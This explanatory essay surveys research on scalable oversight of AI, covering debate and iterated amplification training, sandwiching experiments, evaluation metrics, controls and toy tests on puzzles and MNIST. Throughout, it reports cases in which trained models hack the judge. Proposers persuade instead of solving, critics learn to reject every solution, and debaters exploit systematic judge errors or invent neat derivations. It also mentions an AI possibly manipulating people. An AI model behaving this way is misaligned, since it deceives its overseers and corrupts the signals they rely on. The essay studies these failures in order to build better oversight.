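Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same answer. Neither player has to defend a falsehood, but if they agree, the judge may have little to decide between. Assigning opposite sides guarantees a dispute, but it trains one player to argue for a wrong answer whenever only one side is right. It also doesn't train players to choose an answer, since their answers are assigned. Kenton and colleagues mix the two arrangements by letting the proposer choose its solution freely but rewarding the critic only when the judge rejects that solution. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did.

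The judge's task also matters. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. If a critic finds a real error in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, and the judge may then have to solve the problem alone, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The order of turns gives one side an advantage. In a two-turn debate the critic speaks last, so the proposer cannot correct a false accusation. Letting the proposer reply fixes this, but then the critic cannot answer the proposer's last claims. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. The players could make their statements simultaneously, which is fair but may be noisier or harder to learn. The judge could read two debates with the order reversed, which takes twice the effort. Or the disadvantaged player could get extra points, as the second player does in Go. Extra points work only if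 the judge gives a graded score, or if yes-or-no verdicts are random enough for their average to serve as a graded score.

A graded score also discourages gambling. Suppose a proposer can make an honest but weak case that will reliably get three of the eight votes, or a misleading argument that has a 40% chance of getting six votes and otherwise gets none. If the reward is the share of votes, the honest case earns 0.375 and the misleading one averages 0.3. If the reward is 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, the honest case earns nothing and the misleading one averages 0.4. Irving and colleagues note that a losing player looking for a long shot could also find a subtle argument that matters, so some risk-taking may be useful.

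If the two players share weights, they stay roughly equal in ability, and neither can easily invent lies that the other is too weak to refute. Sharing also saves memory, although Kenton and colleagues warn that learning one role can interfere with learning the other. Irving and colleagues also propose letting each player read the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. They expect this to make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

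Freezing the opponent gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against one version of Google's Gemini, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains levelled off once it had found that opponent's weaknesses. A model trained by self-play improved its reasoning scores even though its win rate against its own recent versions stayed between 50% and 53%, so a steady reward in self-play doesn't mean the model has stopped learning.

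The judge usually stays frozen as well, so the debaters can exploit any systematic mistake it makes throughout training. Updating the judge could fix such mistakes, but this requires a source of corrections. Irving and colleagues rejected training the judge together with the debaters in their experiment because it would assume knowledge of the true answers, which nobody has in the cases debate is meant for. If the judge is a model that predicts human verdicts, a developer could keep adding new verdicts to its training data, but the judge would still track what people find convincing, including their errors.

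### From subquestions to a training target

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person who splits up questions and X for the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is the combined system of H and several copies of X. A second model, H′, imitates H and does most of the work. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A program draws a question Q. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and H uses the reply to choose the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions H gives a final answer A, and the program stores the whole exchange.
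2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H did, both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. The program draws more questions. H′ takes H's place, X answers the subquestions, and the program stores only the pair (Q, A).
4. X trains on the pairs by supervised learning.

If the question is 8 × 17, H′ might ask for 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. X replies 80 and 56, H′ adds them, and the pair "8 × 17, 136" goes into the training set. The update to X is

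Δθ ∝ ∇ log X(A | Q)

This is the reinforcement-learning formula with Ψ fixed at 1, applied to a text that X did not write in one step. The text does not include the subquestions, so X learns to go from question to answer and may take a different route than H did.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and the cycle can start once X has learned to copy those answers. The method needs H to be able to answer small questions and to break large tasks into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can also split "defend these servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

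X must be trained on the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, so the training's designers must choose a set of questions that covers both. H′ needs constant updating because the subanswers it receives change as X improves. To keep the targets from shifting too abruptly, Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from a version of X whose weights were averaged over about a thousand recent training batches. Each target took between three and ten calls to both models. Since X trained on each question and its target about ten times, the total computation was only about double that of training on ready-made answers.

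No step in the loop compares A with the truth. If X outputs 54 for 8 × 7, the target for 8 × 17 becomes 134, and X learns 134 as readily as it would learn 136. If X makes this error consistently, the error enters every target that depends on 8 × 7.

### Scoring answers instead of supplying them

Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important uses would need reinforcement learning. In that version, the amplified system evaluates X's answers instead of writing its own. If X proposes a transit plan, H questions copies of X about the plan and turns their replies into a score. A reward model learns to predict such scores, and X trains to maximise them. With eight plans for the same city, the program would subtract the mean score from each plan's score and reinforce the better plans, as in debate.

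This suits tasks with many good answers. Two excellent transit plans may share almost no sentences, and a model trained to imitate one gets no credit for producing the other. X can also find a plan that H and the helpers would never have written, as long as they can recognise its merits. But X is now also rewarded for plans that score well for the wrong reasons, so reward hacking becomes a danger again. The helpers offer limited protection because they are copies of X and may share its blind spots.

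Irving and colleagues describe how to bring amplification even closer to debate by rewarding the part of the system that asks subquestions for exposing inconsistencies in the answers. That part then acts much like a critic, and a person no longer has to think of the right question, which matters when there are too many possible questions to try. Suppose there are 1,024 holiday destinations and a judge can compare two at a time. In a debate, one player names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists. Ordinary amplification would compare the destinations in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and need ten levels of subquestions.

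### Trial and error without an answer key

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, but the model has to produce a good answer in at least one of its attempts, and the judge has to prefer it. If the model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Reinforcing those successes until the model's success rate reaches 2% raises the share of groups with a success to about 15%, so learning speeds up once it has started.

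Fractional rewards can help a model learn before its first success. A solution with one mistake may get three votes from the judge while a hopeless one gets none, so the update moves the model towards the better attempt. But the judge may also give three votes to a wrong solution because it is neatly presented, and the update then moves the model towards neat presentation.

In amplification by imitation, X gets a better target without needing a lucky attempt, because several calls to X, properly combined, can do more than one. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux) offers a way to compare this with reinforcement learning. It describes policy-gradient training as alternating between producing an improved policy and finding the closest policy that the network can represent. Reinforcement learning produces the improvement by giving more weight to well-rewarded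 outputs, while amplification produces it by splitting the question.

Expert iteration methods improve a network through search. A slow search guided by the network finds good moves, the network learns to predict them directly, and the better network then guides a better search. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, worked this way. Christiano (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the program learned two functions, one predicting which move the search would choose and the other predicting the winner. For each move, it ran 1,600 steps of search, using these predictions to explore possible continuations. Christiano compares amplification to the same loop, with thinking longer or splitting the question taking the place of the search.

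Amplification differs from expert iteration in what defines success. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one.

| Scheme | Source of improvement | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | Several sampled answers | A comparison with the known answer |
| AlphaZero | Search through possible moves | The rules of the game |
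| Debate | Several sampled solutions and critiques | The judge's verdict |
| Amplification by imitation | Combined answers to subquestions | No separate test, only H's way of splitting and combining |
| Amplification with rewards | Several sampled answers | A score from H and copies of X |

Irving and colleagues call AlphaZero a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Persuasion can't change who wins under those rules, and a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even a game between two players moving at random has a winner. Amplification has no comparable outside source of correction.

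Suppose the model X answers 0 to every multiplication question. Then 8 × 10 and 8 × 7 both come out as 0, so the training target for 8 × 17 is their sum, 0, which matches X's own answer. Splitting the problem is therefore not enough to reveal the mistake. Training corrects it because the human H answers the simplest cases without X's help and knows that 8 × 7 is 56. If H got those cases consistently wrong, for example by doubling every product, X would learn a consistent system of doubled answers. For a question about transit policy, both the answers to the simplest cases and the rules for combining them are human judgements.

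### A correct target that one step cannot reproduce

Even perfect targets may be impossible to learn. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate this with a model that can already add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten. They did not run the example as an experiment. To work out 384 × 19, the model splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and splits those again:

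- 300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700
- 84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596

The sum is 7,296, which is correct. Distillation now requires the model to produce 7,296 in a single call. According to Evans and colleagues, a small multilayer perceptron, a basic network with a few layers of calculation, cannot learn to do this for large numbers, even when trained on correct products. One pass through such a network performs a fixed amount of calculation, whereas the school method needs six single-digit products for 384 × 19 and 36 for a pair of six-digit numbers. In other problems, the number of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so no network can compress every such tree into one call.

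The failure then spreads to later training targets. If the model has learned 84 × 19 badly and answers 1,586, the next target for 384 × 19 will be 7,286, even though H split the question correctly and added without error. If a calculator supplied the targets, this one would still be correct.

Evans and colleagues point out that an approximation may be good enough. AlphaZero's network plays Go well, though not perfectly, and plays much better when it can also search during the game. A developer could likewise keep the amplified system and use it whenever the model's direct answer seems unreliable. Developers could also use reinforcement learning for the distillation step.

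A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it do more calculation in one reply. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* uses this in a training loop. A model solves addition problems step by step, and the next version trains to give the same answers without the steps. The new version is often better, and the loop can repeat with it solving problems step by step.

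The proposer in a debate faces the same limit, since it has to find its answer before the argument begins. Private reasoning lets it do more work than a single pass would, but if a problem needs more than that, all eight solutions in a group will probably be wrong, and the judge's votes can only rank them by how convincing they are.

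## How an experiment can show that the intended behaviour was learned

A reward curve cannot show whether a proposer is solving problems or only persuading the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

To test whether a model learned the intended behaviour, experimenters score it against an answer key that they keep out of training. The training must run as it would if nobody knew the answers.

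### Sandwiching

Most of these experiments derive from a proposal in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra was interested in models that know more about a subject than the people training them but less than an expert. Her example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which had absorbed a lot of medical text but tended to write about symptoms like a random internet user. She asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give the advice a doctor would give. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people training it and that of the doctors. Neither the doctors nor any data from them can be used in training.

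*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts then check whether they are right. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because once models surpass all experts, no expert will be able to report a failure.

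Bowman and colleagues also introduced a shortcut that most debate experiments now use. If the task is a set of questions with an answer key, the key can replace the experts. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but the key can be used to check only the final answer, while an expert could also check the reasoning.

The answer key can also influence training through the outer loop, in which researchers choose their methods by trial and error. A team that tries twenty prompts for the judge and keeps the most accurate one has used the key to choose its method. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from weak ones and consulted the true answers many times while developing their methods. To limit this effect, they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in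 *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, acknowledge that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, which could favour debate. Reporting a run's peak accuracy also relies on the key, since a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes a study in which 16% of the model answers marked wrong were actually right.

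### Two ways to put the judge at a disadvantage

The judge has to be worse at the task than the players, or there is nothing to test. One way to arrange this is to hide a text from the judge.

The usual source of texts is QuALITY, a set of reading questions by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Writers read whole stories and articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Two other groups of readers then tried each question, one with no time limit and the other with 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, plus five seconds to answer. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 questions that most of the untimed readers found clear and answerable. Skimming isn't enough for half of these, which most of the timed readers got wrong.

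Debate experiments usually cut the four answer options to two. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, with a tool to check that each quotation is genuine. Bowman and colleagues used a milder restriction, in which people could open the story but had only five minutes.

Withholding the story from the judge is a reasonable model of a supervisor who lacks time or access, like the lawyer who cannot read every record. The experimenter can also measure the gap this creates by testing the judge with and without the story. But the judge could check any claim unaided if it had the text, so the debate may help only by finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives this as a likely reason why debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Checked quotations also give the judge a few facts that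 nobody can fake, and a dispute over whether a research plan is sound may offer nothing comparable.

Alternatively, the judge can see everything but be less capable than the players. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued that people and superhuman AI will differ in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information. They therefore added mathematics, coding and logic questions with smaller models as judges. Experimenters can widen the gap by limiting how much the judge reasons, or by giving only the players a tool such as a calculator.

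Using a weaker model as the judge fairly closely matches one likely practice, in which a company uses its previous model to supervise the next. It is less certain how well this setup represents human supervision. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from people. They add that today's strong models learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, which may make it easier to elicit good performance on those tasks than on superhuman ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate helped human judges but gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit.

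The judge also has to be at a real disadvantage. If it can already tell right solutions from wrong ones, every protocol will do well. Wells and colleagues saw this when they used a copy of the debaters' model as the judge and could no longer distinguish the protocols' training curves.

### Three scores that can come apart

An experimenter with an answer key can score how often the judge's verdict is right and how often the proposer's answer is right. Scoring the honesty of the arguments is a separate and much harder task.

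Many debate experiments measure only the judge's accuracy. They show that a debate helps the judge reach the right verdict, which is necessary for a good reward, but they don't establish that a model trained on that reward improves. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, drew this distinction in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The proposer's accuracy matters most for a developer who plans to use the trained model's answers without further debate. If debates continue while the system is in use, as Buhl and colleagues propose, the judge's accuracy matters too.

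The proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, as Wells and colleagues observed in a run where the critic learned to condemn every solution and the judge increasingly agreed with it. A formula that Gupta and Joshi discuss helps to explain why. Let J be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. If the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the solution is right, and training subtracts the group's mean reward, then the average update is J times what a perfect judge would produce.

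Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, its accuracy is 75% and J is 0.5. After the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting more solutions, the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 60%, but J is still 0.2, so right solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones and the proposer keeps improving, though more slowly. The formula does not cover systematic mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

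Honesty can differ from both kinds of accuracy. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes, and truthfulness as reporting what is true. An answer key tests only whether the final answer is true. A proposer scores zero if it honestly states a wrong answer it believes, and gets full marks if it reaches the right answer and then invents a neater derivation for the judge. Wells and colleagues would have preferred to measure honesty but found it hard to make precise. Experimenters can get some evidence about honesty by checking quotations, reading the players' private reasoning, or counting attacks on correct solutions, though such an attack may be an honest mistake. To help distinguish mistakes from dishonesty, Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic to say whether solutions were right. It learned this reasonably well, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain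 all the false accusations in their debates.

### Putting numbers on the result

#### Share of the gap recovered

Burns and colleagues introduced a measure of how far a method gets from a lower reference point, the floor, towards the roofline:

gap recovered = (method − floor) / (roofline − floor)

If training on the judge alone reaches 60% accuracy, debate reaches 66% and training on the answer key reaches 75%, debate has recovered 6 of the 15 percentage points in the gap, or 40%.

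The result depends on the choice of floor. Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own score, while Kenton and colleagues used the score from training on the judge alone. If the judge in the example could solve 50% of the problems itself, using its own score as the floor would give 16/25, or 64%, for the same run. When the gap between floor and roofline is narrow, small changes in the score also change the percentage a lot. With a floor of 72% and a roofline of 75%, a score of 74% recovers two thirds of the gap, but 73% recovers only one third. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy.

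#### The judge's correlation with the truth

A judge's plain accuracy can be misleading when most solutions are right, because a judge that approves nearly everything will score well. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, avoids this by using all four combinations of verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Here are two invented judges, each with 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones to assess:

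| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (TP) | 76 | 64 |
| Right solutions rejected (FN) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| MCC | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking, but the MCC can also fall because the proposer gets better. The discerning judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. At those rates, its MCC is 0.60 when half of the solutions are right and 0.51 when 80% are right. A proposer that improved from 50% to 80% accuracy would therefore lower the MCC without exploiting anything. Improvement can't explain the drop if the proposer's accuracy falls too.

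#### The reward for telling the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue against evaluating a protocol by the judge's accuracy. Their example is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer on easy questions, so the judge would be highly accurate even though it provides no oversight.

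Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what a model would earn by arguing for each side:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. These come from two separate conversations, so they needn't add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. If p(false) is only 0.2, the difference rises to 1.39. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the model is rewarded as much for lying as for telling the truth.

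The measure describes an incentive, which a model may not learn to follow. It also relies on a model prompted to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues state that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. A model that has learned to deceive the judge over thousands of training steps might get a much higher p(false).

### Controls and the explanations they rule out

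A debate-trained proposer may become more accurate for several reasons unrelated to debate, and an experiment needs a separate comparison to test each one.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The judge answers with no help | The judge already knew the answers |
| Training on the judge alone, with no critic | Any training against this judge would have helped as much |
| Consultancy | The judge needed an argument from a stronger model, but not an opponent |
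| An untrained critic | Criticism helps, but training the critic adds nothing |
| Extra reasoning for a lone proposer | The gain comes from more computation |
| The roofline | A poor result means that the model could not learn the task from any reward |
| Several seeds | The difference is luck |

Training on the judge alone is the most important comparison, because accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over experiments in which models improved at mathematics after training on random rewards. Some researchers suspect that the models had memorised the test questions, and others could not reproduce the gains consistently. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model trained on the same outputs and random rewards, but their results differed over 16 paired runs. An improvement may therefore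 be due more to the model than to its reward.

The comparison best isolates the critic's effect when everything else stays the same. Kenton and colleagues had to quarter the learning rate for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning. A judge-alone run at the same reduced rate would separate the effect of slower learning from that of the critic.

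Consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever it argues. The judge will be right in 90% of the cases where the consultant argues for the correct answer and 10% of the cases where it argues for the wrong one, or 50% overall. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 85% of the time, the same judge would be right 78% of the time. If debate beats the assigned version, that mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

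A control with an untrained critic tests whether self-play is needed. The evidence so far conflicts. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found no clear benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer, though it selected among sampled outputs instead of training the models. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Wells and colleagues note that their experiment lacked an untrained-critic control.

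A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and the outcome can depend heavily on it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which ten runs against one judge differed only in their seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If debate and its baseline each collapsed half the time, a single run of each would wrongly suggest that debate prevents collapse in one comparison out of four. With three runs of each, the chance that all the debate runs survive and all the baselines collapse is 1 in 64. Drawing more answers per question does not remove the need for more runs. Kenton and colleagues note that answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them as independent overstates the certainty of a result.

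### Questions with no answer key

Even with all these controls, an experiment covers only questions that somebody can already answer. Cotra replies that a method that works in many subjects, and for supervisors at several levels of ability, would probably not stop working just as models pass the best humans. Researchers can test part of this claim by developing a method on one subject and applying it unchanged to another, where they have an answer key but don't consult it until the end. Concluding that the method also works on questions without an answer key would still be an extrapolation.

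A mathematical answer gives the judge something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions a judge will find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible or flattering. Wells and colleagues suggest mixing some questions with known answers into training on open-ended tasks, so that developers can check the judge periodically. This would detect a general decline in the judge's performance, but not a weakness that appears only on the open-ended tasks.

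Even an expert may not know what someone wants. Michael points out that people often misstate their wishes and sometimes misunderstand them. He proposes "specification sandwiching", in which a person writes down what they want, then reflects on it with an AI's help and writes it down again. The test is whether the person, looking back, thinks the second version is better. But he acknowledges that an AI could manipulate someone into thinking so.

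## Tests on small problems with known answers

The first experiments on amplification and debate used problems that a short program can solve, so exact answers were easy to get. Christiano and colleagues trained networks by amplification on five algorithmic puzzles to test whether a network can learn from the training signal that amplification produces. Irving and colleagues held debates about pictures of handwritten digits. They did not train the debaters, so their experiment instead examined whether telling the truth is the winning strategy.

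### Five puzzles and a scripted decomposer

In each puzzle, the model X receives a collection of facts and answers questions about them. A short program plays the part of H, the person who splits up questions, and follows a fixed rule. H never sees the whole collection. It can ask X subquestions, and it can look up single facts, such as whether a link runs from one point to another. These lookups always return the correct answer. At full size, the puzzles look like this:

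| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule for rearranging 64 items | Where is item x after k rearrangements? | Apply half of the k rearrangements, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
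| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each six-digit binary string | What is the sum over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in place of the first \*, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
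| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

Training starts with puzzles of size 8 and increases to size 64. The program raises the size whenever X matches at least 85% of its training targets. H′, the model that imitates H, produces those targets using X's own answers to subquestions, so the program can decide when to raise the size without an answer key.

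H answers "?" when the subanswers contradict one another or don't determine an answer. Christiano and colleagues left these cases out of the calculation for the 85% rule, because otherwise X could pass by learning to predict "?".

For comparison, a network of the same kind learned from correct answers, also with a curriculum, because supervised learning was too slow without one. Amplification came close to the supervised network's accuracy on all five puzzles, but took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question.

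Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, too many for people to write, while amplification called the expert, H, only 6,000 to 24,000 times. X still trained on a very large number of question-and-answer pairs, but H′ produced them. So few calls to H were enough because its rules were simple. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, perhaps with a high-quality language model as H′.

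### Permutation powering step by step

A permutation σ is a rule for rearranging items. Take eight items and the rule

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

so σ(1) is 4 and σ(4) is 7. Write σᵏ(x) for the result of applying the rule k times, starting from x. H splits such questions with two identities:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))  and  σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is σ¹⁰(1). H asks X for σ⁵(1), and X outputs 5. H then asks for σ⁵(5), X outputs 7, and the pair "σ¹⁰(1), 7" goes into the training set. X learned σ⁵(1) the same way at an earlier stage, when H asked for σ²(1), which is 7, and σ²(7), which is 8, then looked up σ(8), which is 5. H can find σ² without X because it takes only two lookups.

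The exponents run from 2 to 63 and fall into five levels. H needs no help with 2 and 3. Exponents 4 to 7 depend on answers from that first level, 8 to 15 on the second, 16 to 31 on the third, and 32 to 63 on the fourth. If the program drew every exponent equally often, 52% of the questions would come from the top level and only 3% from the bottom one, which all the others depend on. Christiano and colleagues instead gave each level a fifth of the questions, so that X would also practise the subquestions H asks.

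Splitting σ⁶³ all the way down takes 63 lookups, the same number as applying the rule one step at a time. Once X has learned the level below, H needs only two answers from X and one lookup.

### How errors build up

X learns the levels in order, starting with the one that H can answer alone. At every level X is less accurate than its target, because it is learning to imitate that target. The target is slightly less accurate than X is at the level below, because H needs two correct subanswers.

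To see how this adds up, suppose that X reproduces a correct target 99% of the time at every level, that its errors are independent, and that one wrong subanswer makes the target wrong.

| Exponents | Targets that are right | Answers from X that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 4–7 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 8–15 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 16–31 | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| 32–63 | 74.0% | 73.2% |

If X copies correctly with probability p, its accuracy at level d is p raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1, which is p³¹ at the top level. Top-level accuracy is 96.9% when p is 99.9%, but under 1% when p is 85%, the threshold for moving to a larger puzzle. X therefore has to keep improving on small exponents long after it passes 85%.

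The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that X copies wrong targets as faithfully as right ones. If the wrong targets are random, a network that learns the general pattern will avoid copying many of them and end up more accurate than its targets. This does not help with mistakes that X makes consistently.

### An overseer that makes mistakes

The scripted H never splits a question wrongly, but a person sometimes would. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out to study the effect of such mistakes using the code from the five-puzzle experiment, which he and William Saunders had adapted so that others could run it. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he wrote that he wanted to know when amplification raises an overseer's failure rate and when it lowers it. If amplification lowered the rate by itself, developers might not need separate reliability measures, such as taking the majority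 answer from several copies of X. He planned to add errors to the overseer and to replace supervised learning with reinforcement learning.

Möhn's first runs used supervised learning to train a tiny model on easy tasks. Encouragingly, X learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that supplied its targets, as one would expect if the added errors averaged out. He thought he learned little else from the runs. Some results only confirmed how the code worked, and his mistakes made others useless.

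He reported no results with reinforcement learning. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he wrote that his funding had ended in January 2020 and that two funds had turned down his applications for more.

The missing half of the project, amplification with reinforcement learning, was probably the more important one. In that version X proposes the answers, so it can learn to exploit any systematic error in the overseer's approval, whereas in supervised amplification it has no influence over which of the overseer's answers are wrong. Möhn's supervised result is therefore weak evidence about the reinforcement learning version.

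### Finding a better path by trying one

The shortest-path puzzle includes some trial and error, even though X trains by imitation. To work out a distance, H has to ask X for the first point on the path from x to y, and X's early suggestions are poor. H improves them as follows:

1. It asks X for the first point and keeps the reply as a candidate.
2. It gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, with equal chances.
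3. It checks that both candidates really are neighbours of x.
4. If they are, it asks X how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one.

Suppose x has two neighbours, a, which is five steps from y, and b, which is three steps from y, and X always suggests a. Half the time H tries a random neighbour, and half of those times the neighbour is b. H then compares the distances and answers b, so a quarter of the targets are now b. If X learns to match the proportions in its targets, the share of its answers that are a falls from 100% to 75% after one round, then to 47%, 23%, 8% and 2% over the next four.

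Nobody supplied the right answer, but the improvement depends on X ranking the two distances correctly, and X learns distances from the same process. If X incorrectly ranked a as closer, H would discard b each time it came up. Exploration is also easy here because a point has only two outgoing links on average, whereas a random change to a transit plan would rarely be an improvement.

### The same answers by another route

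X matched the supervised network's accuracy, which shows that it can learn from targets built by amplification, even though those targets shift during training and contain errors. This does not show that X answers questions by splitting them, because the supervised network answered equally well without any training on how H splits questions.

Several procedures would give the right answers in permutation powering. A network could find the length of the cycle, divide k by it and keep the remainder. In the eight-item example, all the items lie on one cycle of length eight, so ten steps have the same effect as two. The network could also compute σ², σ⁴ and σ⁸ for all the items at once and combine the ones it needs, or it could halve the exponent, as H does. All three methods give 7 for σ¹⁰(1). The training objective compares only the answers, so it does not favour H's method over the others.

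Christiano and colleagues expect the learned procedure to differ from the one used in training, and see this as an advantage. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. A model that had to follow H's method would be at a disadvantage compared with one trained without that restriction.

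This freedom makes X harder to oversee, because H's rule determines which answers X should give, but H has not checked the steps X takes to reach them. This may not matter on questions like those in training, because the targets determine the answer. On unfamiliar questions, such as those with exponents of several hundred, two procedures that agreed throughout training can give different answers.

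Researchers could test X on such exponents. They could also check whether its errors on σ¹⁰ follow from its errors on σ⁵, as they would if it were halving the exponent, or examine the network's internal calculations. The published comparison covers only accuracy.

### Debating a digit one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained beforehand to recognise a digit from four or six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. Both players saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels. They could not misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only through its choice of pixels. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won.

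In the main version, the liar must name a digit before the first move. For each picture, the experimenters played out all nine possible lies and counted a success only if the honest player beat every one. With a judge that ignored the pixels, about one picture in ten would still count as a success. In the harder version, the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge's best guess is any wrong digit.

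| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie named in advance | Debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest player wins much more often when the liar has to name the lie in advance. If the picture shows a 4 and the honest player has just revealed a pixel that rules out 9, a liar who hasn't committed to 9 can start steering the judge towards 7. Turn order also matters more when the lie can change. With four pixels and a lie that could change, the honest player won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With the lie fixed, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

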